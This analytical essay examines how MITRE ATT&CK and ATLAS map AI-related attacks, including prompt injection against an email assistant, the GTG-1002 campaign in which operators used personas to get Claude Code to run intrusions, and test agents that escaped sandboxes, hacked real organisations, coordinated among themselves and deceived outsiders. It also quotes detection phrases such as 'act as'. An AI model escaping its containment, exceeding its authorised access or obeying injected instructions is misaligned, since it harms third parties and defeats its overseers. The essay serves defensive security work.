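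MITRE could review the 50 entries in the middle group at each ATT&CK release, add to ATT&CK the techniques that ordinary security teams are likely to meet, and put the new ID in the ATLAS entry at the same time. MITRE already says that adversaries have used these techniques, so the usual reason for keeping them out of ATT&CK doesn't apply. Some already have an equivalent there that isn't marked as one, such as User Execution and, since October, direct prompt injection. Others, including copying a model through its API and poisoning training data, may be too far from ordinary intrusions. Some techniques fall between these, such as AI Agent Tool Poisoning, which affects any company that installs tools for its agents and which ATT&CK describes only as a supply chain compromise.

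Until then, analysts mapping an attack through an agent will get the most complete record if they use ATT&CK for each step that has a good match and add an ATLAS ID where the ATT&CK label leaves out something important. For the sales manager's email, that means T1566 and T1698 for the delivery and the injection, plus AML.T0053 for the assistant's use of its tools and AML.T0086 for sending the contract out in a tool call.

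## Can ATT&CK describe an attack in which the AI does the work, or has no outside attacker?

In most of the attacks so far, the AI belonged to the victim. When intruders use their own AI to carry out an attack, the victim's logs record scans, logins and copied files, which ATT&CK has covered for years. Using a year of records from its own service, Anthropic argues that a list of such steps misses what makes these intruders dangerous.

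### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques in each summary and mapped them to ATT&CK v18, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

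Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move through a network they had already entered:

| Technique or tactic | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities (T1587), mostly writing malware | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 65% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 56% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 55% |
| Lateral Movement, any technique | 6.5% |

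These figures describe what people used Claude for, which may differ from what they did to a victim. Someone who asked for code to disguise malware counts under T1027 even if they never sent the malware to anyone. An intruder who used Claude to write malware and then moved through the network without Claude would not count under Lateral Movement, because Anthropic would not have seen the movement.

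### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

$$R = T + V + I, \qquad T \le 35,\quad V \le 35,\quad I \le 30$$

*T*, for threat, covers how clear the person's bad intent was, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection. *V*, for vulnerability, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm, with the most points for programmatic access and for agentic tools such as Claude Code. *I* is the actual or potential impact.

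Risk formulas traditionally multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose someone has built working malware with Claude and scores 25 for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but has no known victim and so scores 0 for impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 55. Guru and colleagues chose addition to notice such people early. They accept that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

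The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, but the mix shifted slightly. Account Discovery, which an intruder does after getting into a system, became 8.9% more common, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%.

The rise to 56% is a change within the study's sample and can't be read as a trend among attackers in general. Anthropic chose the accounts in the sample from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail to map them, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. They say that more people are using AI for attacks, but the two percentages don't measure that growth. The study also leaves out anyone who used another company's models or ran an open one on their own computer.

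Anthropic devised the score, and Claude grades one part of it, the person's technical skill. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of that grade by removing it. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the overall ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). They report no similar test for the points given to agentic tools, but those points may matter little for comparing accounts, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.

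Another result may be partly circular. The 54 accounts that used Claude for Lateral Movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. But Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight "in our scoring". If lateral movement itself adds points, we would expect those accounts to score higher.

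### GTG-1002: ordinary techniques, top score

The study's main argument rests on one espionage campaign. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, probably linked to China, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to MITRE, the operators split the attacks into small tasks and gave the model invented personas so that it would not refuse.

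The group connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools through the Model Context Protocol. Claude scanned the targets, got into at least one network through a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and passwords there, and used them to reach other systems. It used the results of each step to choose what to probe next, and changed its approach when it found systems it had not been prepared for. People set the overall direction and ordered the final download of the stolen data.

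GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but its ATT&CK profile of 30 techniques across 13 tactics resembled those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques. Across the sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in scores.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the danger lay in the orchestration, meaning how the AI chained the steps together with little human help. ATT&CK had no ID for this chaining, though all 13,873 observations had one. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics, for behaviors such as choosing targets autonomously, and say they are discussing this with MITRE.

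The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the numbers make it look. The researchers began by looking for ATT&CK techniques in their summaries, so they could not record anything that was not a technique. The fact that every observation had an ID is therefore little evidence that ATT&CK is complete. GTG-1002 also broke into government systems in several countries, and a human team that did the same would have received a high impact score too. The comparison does show that counting techniques is a poor way to measure risk, but it includes no similar campaign run by people, so it cannot establish how much of GTG-1002's risk came from autonomy.

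### Does it matter who decided?

A supporter of ATT&CK can reply that it records what an intruder did, and that who or what decided to do it is a separate matter. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes this view of a later case, saying that what was new was "the speed and autonomy of the operator", not its actions. A stolen key gives access to the same systems whether a person or a model uses it, and the company has to revoke it either way.

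The victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a model made the decisions, either. Anthropic knew how little the operators of GTG-1002 had done because it had the transcripts. The victims had only their own logs, where a model working through a list of servers may look much like a script or a busy team. If MITRE added a technique for AI orchestration, most ATT&CK users would have no evidence for recording it.

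However, ATT&CK distinguishes attacks by how they are carried out more than this reply implies. It has separate techniques for Automated Collection (T1119) and Automated Exfiltration (T1020), although an intruder can also collect and send data by hand. The design paper also allows a new entry if defenders would need different measures, and an attack's speed can change which measures they need. The attackers in the 2021 Conti case took five days to reach the encryption stage, so a team that reviewed its alerts every morning would have had several chances to stop them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. A team that reviewed its alerts only in the morning might not have noticed that attack until it was over.

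Orchestration fits poorly as an ATT&CK technique because it has no immediate goal of its own. MITRE could list it under Execution, beside the commands it consists of, or under every tactic, where it wouldn't help an analyst identify the attacker's purpose. Guru and colleagues are right to ask for something other than another technique in the matrix. But their proposal combines the order of an attack's steps, their speed, and who chose them, and ATT&CK and its companion formats can already record the first two.

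### Campaigns and attack flows

Facts about a whole attack fit most naturally in a campaign, a type of entry that MITRE introduced in October 2022 and defines as intrusion activity "conducted over a specific period of time with common targets and objectives". ATT&CK has included GTG-1002's attack as campaign C0062 since v19 or earlier.

A campaign entry gives the overall period of an attack but not how fast the attack moved. The data file for MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* lists the techniques, all with the same score, but doesn't record when or in what order they were used. A reader learns that the attack took place in September 2025, but can't tell whether the AI took ten minutes or two weeks to get from the web server to the databases.

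Attack Flow, the format used in HiddenLayer's OpenClaw case, can hold this information. It represents an attack as a graph in which each action points to the ones it made possible, and it has optional fields for when an action started and ended. It can also record a condition, such as whether a password worked, with a different next action for each result. For GTG-1002, a flow could show the web server leading to the keys and the keys leading to the databases, and the number of minutes between steps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* lists more advanced analysis of attack flows among its plans for 2026.

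| Fact about the attack | Where an analyst can record it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Technique IDs | Little |
| That an AI did it | Procedure text | An ID or field to search by |
| The order of the steps | Attack Flow | A place in the campaign entry |
| The speed | Start and end times in Attack Flow | Often the logs to fill them in |
| Who chose the next step | Procedure text | A standard field |
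| Where a person had to approve | Procedure text | A standard field |

The gap is in the last two rows. MITRE could close most of it by adding a field to the campaign or procedure that records how far people directed the activity. Analysts without the attacker's transcripts could enter "unknown". Adding this field would be a smaller change than adding a new set of categories.

At present, only the wording of the procedure text shows whether the AI or a person did the work. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for GTG-1002 and names Claude Code in 23 of them. Only under Automated Collection does it say that the AI worked "without human direction". Under Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), it mentions that a person first reviewed and approved the stolen data. An export of the technique IDs without the text omits these details.

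The two mappings of GTG-1002 also differ. MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement, but none of the 26 entries in its mapping belongs to the Lateral Movement tactic. Guru and colleagues list two that do, Remote Services: SSH (T1021.004) and Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210). The mappings probably differ because MITRE worked from Anthropic's public report of November 2025, while Anthropic had its own records. But an analyst who compared campaigns using MITRE's data would miss this campaign's lateral movement, the tactic that Guru and colleagues found to be the best marker of a high-risk account. Adding those two techniques to MITRE's mapping would be easier than agreeing on a new category, and probably more useful in the short term.

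MITRE's entry has no technique for the invented personas either. Since v20, an analyst could try Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), because the operators typed misleading instructions into a model. The technique fits poorly, though, because the model was the operators' own tool and the organisations they broke into had no connection to it.

### What version 20 did with the Mexican breach

Guru and colleagues published their complaint in June 2026, and MITRE released ATT&CK v20 in October. MITRE named the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its biggest additions, so it clearly considers such attacks within ATT&CK's scope.

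The work in the Mexican government breach was divided between human and AI much as it was in GTG-1002. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report on research by the security startup Gambit Security. An unknown person asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks and write scripts to exploit them. Claude warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on the government's computers. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

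MITRE recorded the breach as it had recorded GTG-1002, with an ordinary technique for the PowerShell payload and Claude Code named in the procedure text. This answers the part of the complaint about visibility, because a reader of the entry learns that an AI ran the payload, but not the part about orchestration. The AI techniques known to be new in v20 cover prompt injection and data that leaves through agents, but not an intruder's AI chaining ordinary steps. A command gets the same label whether an AI ran it as one of thousands or someone ran it once from an administrator's stolen account.

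Letting an AI do the work may also make ATT&CK less useful for telling attackers apart. Analysts compare technique profiles to judge whether two intrusions have the same author. Trend Micro, a security company, found two campaigns that used agentic AI against governments and financial organisations in Latin America. The campaigns shared tools and had strikingly similar tactics, but one group worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese, and Trend Micro concluded that they were probably separate. The shared tools are also popular with human intruders, so the overlap may mean little. But if many groups let similar models choose their next step, their profiles may grow alike, and analysts will need other clues, such as language, to distinguish them. This problem will come up more often as attackers move from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents, a shift that Google Threat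 Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described in November 2026.

### Agents that broke in without an attacker

In GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach, somebody wanted the data. In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed cases in which nobody did.

Both companies had been testing how well their models could attack computer systems, in environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of its models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI describes what they did as "dangerous actions that no human directed" and says it was misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

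After that disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to three real organisations' systems. Internet access had been left open by mistake, and the models had been told in their prompt that they had none, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) than to a failure of the model's alignment.

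That reading is convenient for Anthropic, but the company's own account complicates it. One model recognised that its target was real and continued, while the most recent model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) identifies purpose as the main difference, since OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test and Anthropic's apparently were not.

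More cases followed in August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found models under test deceiving people outside the test and planting prompt injections. So an agent has already carried out one of the techniques MITRE added in v20, with no human adversary behind it.

### Does ATT&CK need an adversary?

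MITRE describes each tactic as something "the adversary is trying to" do, and no adversary in the usual sense was behind the test agents. But for the organisation whose systems the agents entered, this made less difference than it might seem.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. During those five days, Hugging Face's staff had to treat the event as an intrusion by an unknown attacker. ATT&CK suited that task because the intruder had stolen credentials, run commands and spread to further machines. An entry written on 16 July would have listed the correct techniques, and only the actor would have needed changing on 21 July.

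Secure Blink, a security vendor, nevertheless argued that the case fits ATT&CK's campaign category badly, because no human gave orders and there was no command and control channel or lasting infrastructure. The claim about command and control conflicts with the account of the victim, Hugging Face, which Cyber Daily quotes as describing "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services". No human gave orders, but the case can still be a campaign, because MITRE requires a common objective and does not mention humans in its definition. The agents' objective was to pass a test. MITRE also accepts campaigns that it cannot link to any known actor.

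ATT&CK's tactics also apply, at least to the individual steps. An agent that searches a server for passwords has the immediate goal that ATT&CK calls Credential Access, whatever the passwords are for. The developer may know more about that goal than investigators know about a human intruder's, because it has the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may not fully explain why the model acted.

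ATT&CK stops fitting the case well when an analyst has to record the actor. Deepwatch, a security firm that mapped the case to ATT&CK and ATLAS, listed an "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, the type of record that threat databases use for hacking groups. That is a reasonable use of the available form, but it can mislead defenders about what to expect. They track a group because it is likely to come back with the same methods and aims, whereas whether these agents come back depends on how OpenAI contains its tests.

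The orchestration also differed from GTG-1002's. In GTG-1002, people built the scaffolding that let Claude chain steps together. According to OpenAI, its agents were supposed to work separately but found ways to communicate and began to divide the work among themselves. Guru and colleagues had in mind roughly a new ATT&CK category defined as an adversary's use of AI orchestration. That category would not cover a group of agents that nobody had organised.

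### Insider, rogue agent or accident?

From OpenAI's side, the same event looks more like misuse by an insider, someone who has legitimate access and exceeds it. OpenAI itself had put the models on its machines. Trend Micro's *Inside the OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident* points out that an agent using its own valid credentials and tools does not resemble malware, which is also why insiders are hard to catch. As Trend Micro puts it, "Telemetry reveals behavior, not intent." Classifying the event as insider misuse would point a company to sensible measures, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

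The comparison with insiders has limits. Insider programmes look for motives and circumstances such as a grudge, debts or an approaching departure, which an agent doesn't have, and a company can't deter a model by threatening to dismiss it. Insider labels are also no use to Hugging Face, which had never given the agents access.

Anthropic's incidents more closely resemble a hired security tester breaking into the wrong company because the client supplied a bad address. Nobody would call the tester an insider threat, and it would be unfair to call them an adversary, at least until they notice the mistake and carry on.

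OWASP's separate list for agentic applications has a category called Rogue Agents, for agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. It is the best match for OpenAI's case, because it doesn't require an attacker and attributes the problem to the agent's behaviour. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because those models left their authorised scope unknowingly while doing their assigned task, and a misconfigured network was the more immediate cause. The category also doesn't describe the steps an agent takes, so Hugging Face could not have used it to work out which credentials to replace.

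Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes the incident to how OpenAI supervised its tests. That may well be right, but a catalogue of intruder behaviour such as ATT&CK has no way to record that cause. A useful record of such a case therefore needs ATT&CK for the steps on each affected system, OWASP's category or plain prose for the cause, and an actor field that allows "AI system under test" and the name of whoever was running it.

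MITRE will also have to decide whether these cases meet its requirement that new techniques have evidence of real use by adversaries. The agents' actions began as laboratory tests but reached real companies' servers. If an agent finds a new way into a network during such an escape, MITRE can add the method to ATT&CK only by treating the agent as an adversary or relaxing the rule. Either way, the affected company would need to defend against the method, since someone who read the incident report may use it next.

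## Does a mapping help defenders detect and stop these attacks?

Once an analyst has mapped an attack, each ATT&CK ID leads to advice on detecting and preventing that technique. For attacks through agents, the usefulness of that advice depends on whether a company keeps the relevant records, many of which security teams have not traditionally collected.

### From a technique to an alert

Until October 2025, each technique came with a short note on detection. ReversingLabs, a software security company, gives "Monitor process creation logs" as an example. In v18, MITRE replaced these notes with a chain of linked objects:

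1. A detection strategy sets out the general approach to detecting a technique.
2. Its analytics turn that approach into something a team can search for on a particular platform, such as Windows or a cloud service. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes them as platform-specific.
3. Each analytic points to data components, which are types of record such as Process Creation, and to the log sources where a team can find them.

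In *MITRE ATT&CK v18*, a post on a backup software forum, SteveHeart (2025) traces how ATT&CK links a technique, looking for a victim's backup programs (T1518.002), to a detection strategy (DET0088), then to an analytic (AN0240) and the logs it needs.

Version 19 had 697 techniques and sub-techniques and 697 detection strategies, one for each. In version 20, MITRE counts 706 techniques and sub-techniques but 703 strategies. If each strategy still belongs to a single technique or sub-technique, three techniques or sub-techniques have none, though the totals don't show which.

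The analytics are more specific than the old notes. *Analytics : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists one that MITRE added in v19. It looks for a suspicious incoming message followed quickly by a sensitive action, such as changing file sharing or approving a payment, and raises an alert if the action departs from the usual pattern.

An analytic for indirect prompt injection (T1698) could work the same way, with the agent taking the action instead of a person. For the sales manager's assistant, the strategy would be to detect a model acting on instructions from outside content. The analytic might look for a run in which the assistant reads a stranger's email and then sends a file to an address the manager never mentioned. This chain is an illustration, not MITRE's wording, but it shows which records a team would need. The last column of the table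 is a judgement about typical companies, not a survey result.

| Record | v20 data component | What it shows of the attack | Does an ordinary company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that started on the manager's computer | Process Creation | Nothing unusual | Usually |
| Network connections | Network Traffic Flow | Traffic to the assistant's provider | Often |
| Mail log | Application Log Content | One email in and one email out | Usually, but without the full text |
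| Text in the model's context | Application Log Content | The hidden request | Only if the assistant records it |
| Tool calls | Application Log Content | The order to send the contract | Only if the assistant records them |

The two records that would reveal the attack are the ones a company is least likely to have. They also share a data component with the mail log, so a team that collects "Application Log Content" from its mail server could mark that component as covered without recording any prompts. Nir Mishal, quoted by ReversingLabs, says more generally that organisations still have to map ATT&CK's analytics to their own telemetry and tune them.

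### A permitted application doing permitted things

Security teams monitor laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and flags suspicious behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that the lack of an equivalent for applications built on language models is one of the main barriers to using them safely.

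Ordinary EDR can catch some attacks through agents. In one demonstration in PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS, a web page told the coding assistant Cursor to run a shell command that would send out configuration files containing credentials. Coding assistants routinely start shells, so defenders would notice nothing odd from program names alone, but a log of the full command would show the files and their destination.

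The email assistant leaves no such command. It reads and sends mail, as it does for the manager every day, and the network log shows the usual encrypted connection. MITRE CTID (2024) was planning research on "ambiguous techniques", behaviours that may be malicious or harmless. It planned to search Attack Flows for techniques that tend to occur just before or after the ambiguous one, and to build the analytic on the combination. That would help here only if the log also recorded what happened inside the assistant before it sent the email.

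### What an agent's log has to contain

An investigator needs to know where each piece of text in the context came from. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved document's identifier, search rank, author and how recently it changed, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. With these records, an investigator could trace the forwarded contract back to the stranger's email, then find every other session that had retrieved the email. A document that appears repeatedly in unrelated sessions is suspicious in itself.

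Input to an AI application can come from prompts, files, retrieval systems, agent memory, APIs, tool outputs, browser content, emails and data from online business software, according to the security company CrowdStrike. A log that covers only what users type would miss indirect injection.

The log should also record each tool call with its arguments. An entry that only says "The assistant sent an email" would match half of what the assistant does. Defenders need the recipient's address and the attachment's name to distinguish the theft from the manager's normal work.

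The log should also name the account the agent used for the call and the person whose request started the run. An agent may act with the user's own account or with a service account that can read everyone's files, so without both details an investigator can't tell how much the attacker could have reached. ATT&CK and ATLAS labels don't record this information either.

Finally, the log should include every change to the agent's memory. CraftedSignal (2026), a threat-intelligence feed, advises treating these changes as security events and offers a detection rule for them. OpenClaw keeps its memory and instructions in files on the host computer, so a company can watch for such changes itself. If the provider stores the memory on its own servers, as with ChatGPT, the company depends on what the provider chooses to log.

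These records are useful together only if they share an identifier for the run. Otherwise the investigator has a list of emails read and a list of emails sent, and has to guess which led to which.

Logging all this creates another target, because a complete record of prompts contains the company's confidential mail. Zhang and colleagues include tampering with telemetry among the attacks they consider. They leave out attacks during training, so their scheme would not help anyone find the web pages used to poison a model. They argue for monitoring in a position paper and do not measure how many attacks it would catch.

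### Rules that look for hostile text

Once a company has the prompts, it can search them for signs of an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for invisible characters, text that imitates the markers separating parts of a prompt, and instructions in places that should contain only data. If a tool should return "true" or "false" but instead returns a sentence telling the model to delete a folder, something is clearly wrong. Instructions are a much weaker sign of an attack in a mailbox, because genuine emails are full of requests. "Please send me the latest contract" could come from an attacker or a customer.

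Published detection rules can also flag harmless text. *AWS Bedrock Claude Possible Prompt Injection*, a rule from the log-analysis software company Splunk, searches logs of calls to Claude models on Amazon's cloud for phrases such as "act as" and "from now on". Splunk warns that these phrases are common in legitimate system prompts and creative writing, and that "a match on its own is not evidence of an attack". Security training material, or a user who quotes an attack to report it, can set off a second Splunk rule for injections that arrive through MCP servers.

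Because attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate detection rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant reads a million pieces of text a month and ten contain an injection. A rule that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would raise nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real.

Splunk advises analysts to check who or what supplied the text and whether a request for sensitive data or tools followed it. A team could build those checks into the rule and alert only when suspicious text precedes an unusual tool call. This would remove most of the false alarms, but it requires the linked records described above.

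The 90% in this example is also on the high side, given how easily Hackett, Birch and colleagues got altered prompts past commercial filters. An alert based on the tool call is harder to evade because the attacker can reword the email freely but still has to get the contract out.

Microsoft (2026) has published a playbook for investigating alerts about prompt abuse in AI assistants. One scenario begins when a finance analyst receives what looks like a normal link to a trusted news site. The playbook relies on logged interactions, so a company without these logs cannot follow it.

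### What ATT&CK and D3FEND offer for prevention

ATT&CK also links techniques to mitigations, of which the Enterprise matrix has 44. Version 20 added techniques for attacks on AI but no Enterprise mitigations, so any advice on prompt injection has to come from the existing general list. Limiting an account's permissions is good advice for an agent, but it doesn't help a developer separate a stranger's text from the user's request.

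Microsoft gives more specific advice, recommending several layers of defence against indirect injection, including filtering incoming prompts, marking outside content so that the model treats it as data, and checking whether the agent has drifted from its assigned task. The last suits the sales manager's case, since she asked for calendar entries and the assistant sent a contract. ATLAS lists telemetry logging (AML.M0024) as a mitigation for indirect injection, according to PromptRiskDB, although logging alone does not stop an attack.

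MITRE's D3FEND, which the US National Security Agency funds, is a catalogue of defensive measures. It connects attacks to defences through "artifacts", the things that both act on, such as a file or a network connection. If an attack modifies a file, for example, defenders can use D3FEND to find measures that check or protect files.

For prompt injection, this connection was missing in August 2026. D3FEND had not defined any artifacts "(yet)" for ATLAS's direct and indirect entries, and its pages for them invited contributions. The page for the general entry still listed none on 21 September. That was three weeks before v20, so D3FEND may or may not have since connected T1698 and T1699 to any defences. It would need artifacts such as a prompt, a tool call or an agent's memory to do so.

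### Rehearsing the attack

Security teams can also test their defences by attacking their own systems, which they call emulation. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe MITRE's first emulation scenarios for AI, which cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE wrote them as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that automates computer setup, so that teams can swap in whichever model they use. In May 2026 MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its program for running simulated intrusions.

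Emulation answers questions that a mapping leaves open, such as whether the log captured the hostile text and whether anyone received an alert. But because a model's response varies from run to run, a single attempt proves little. If an injection works 5% of the time, a team that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed:

$$(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Automation makes that many attempts practical. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes running such tests each time developers build the application.

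The chatbot scenarios are a sensible start, but they don't cover what makes agents dangerous. A test of the sales manager's assistant would need a mailbox, a contract and permission to send email, and would have to check whether the email went out.

### Would another analyst choose the same technique?

Detection rules, incident records and emulation plans all carry ATT&CK IDs, but a team can use those IDs to connect them only if their authors chose the same IDs for the same behaviour. Mappings of attacks on AI have sometimes been inconsistent. The two mappings of prompt injection by Tech Jacks Solutions use five different techniques and share only one, and the mappings of GTG-1002 by Anthropic and MITRE differ on lateral movement.

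These individual cases show that mappings can differ, but not how often they do. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote its April article before prompt injection had its own ID, and T1698 and T1699 should remove some of the disagreement.

Language models can label reports much faster than analysts, but a model trained before October 2026 won't use T1698 unless someone gives it the current catalogue. Without it, the model might label every hidden instruction as Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), as some analysts did. Those labels would be consistent but misleading, so a test of automated mapping has to measure accuracy as well as agreement.

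### A field study of threat modelling

Companies also use catalogues before an attack, in threat modelling, where a team examines a system's design and lists what could go wrong. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods to a small company's real system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. They examined the four processes that involve AI and compared the results with the nine risks they judged relevant from OWASP's list of ten.

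| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
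| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

No method found more than four of the nine, and one missed prompt injection in a system that reads strangers' emails. The methods did better on a model's inputs than on what the surrounding software lets the model do.

None of the three methods uses ATT&CK, but ThreatFinderAI draws on ATLAS and still failed to find system prompt leakage. ATLAS had an entry for extracting a system prompt by April 2025, when *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) included it in a table. ThreatFinderAI dates from 2024 and may have used an older copy without that entry. Either way, a catalogue entry helps a team only if the team's method brings it up at the right moment.

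Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods, and ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, scored highest on every question. The developers asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their ticketing system. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that such catalogues can at least make developers aware of attacks they would have overlooked.

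However, the study is small. It covers one system, and the developers read a report on the results instead of applying the methods themselves. The researchers matched the findings to OWASP risks themselves, and did so cautiously, so some of the misses may be partial matches. OWASP has since published a newer list, as Coker reported in August. The results also can't be checked independently, because the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out.

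### The coverage fallacy

Many security teams measure their defences by coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which they have a detection rule. This number is easy to misread. Only two of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in v20 are named for prompt injection, so a team with no rule for either could still report 99.7% coverage.

Suppose the sales manager's company has rules for 90% of the listed techniques, including three of the four steps in the attack on her assistant. The figures in this table are invented.

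| Step | Is there a rule? | Chance that it catches this attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email arrives (T1566) | Yes | 0% | The rule looks for harmful links and attachments |
| The model follows the hidden request (T1698) | Yes | 20% | The rule looks for well-known phrases |
| The assistant reads the contract (T1213) | Yes | 5% | The manager's assistant often reads contracts |
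| The assistant emails the contract out | No | 0% | The team has no rule for agents' tool calls |

If the rules work independently, the chance of at least one alert is

$$1-(1-0)(1-0.20)(1-0.05)(1-0) = 0.24$$

So a team with 90% coverage would miss this attack about three times in four. If the assistant doesn't log its prompts, the second rule has nothing to search and the chance of an alert falls to 5%, but the team's coverage would still be 90% because the rule still exists.

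A detection rule may catch some variants of a technique and miss others. PIAtlas lists many methods of prompt injection, and CrowdStrike notes that one attack may combine several. For example, an indirect injection may imitate the prompt's own markers and replace suspicious words with unusual synonyms. CrowdStrike concludes that the label "prompt injection" is too broad to guide detection. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its conclusion follows from the examples.

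Covering every ATT&CK technique would not solve the problem either, because a decisive step in an attack may not match any of them. One example is the instructions that HiddenLayer planted in OpenClaw's files. A team with a rule for every Persistence technique could still miss them if its rules looked only for code.

A better measure starts from complete attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model a healthcare assistant with attack-defence trees. The attacker's goal, such as leaking patient records, is at the top of each tree, and the branches below show the steps that could lead to it and which must come first. Each defence is attached to the step it makes harder. In their analysis, many threats passed through a few shared points, such as the connection between the assistant and its tools, so a defence at one of those points weakened several attacks.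 The model covers one design and relies partly on assumed scores, but the method works for other systems.

For the sales manager's assistant, the shared point is the tool that sends email. If she has to confirm outgoing messages there, the protection depends on whether she reads the confirmation before she clicks "yes", and no longer on recognising the attacker's wording. The company can test whether she reads it.
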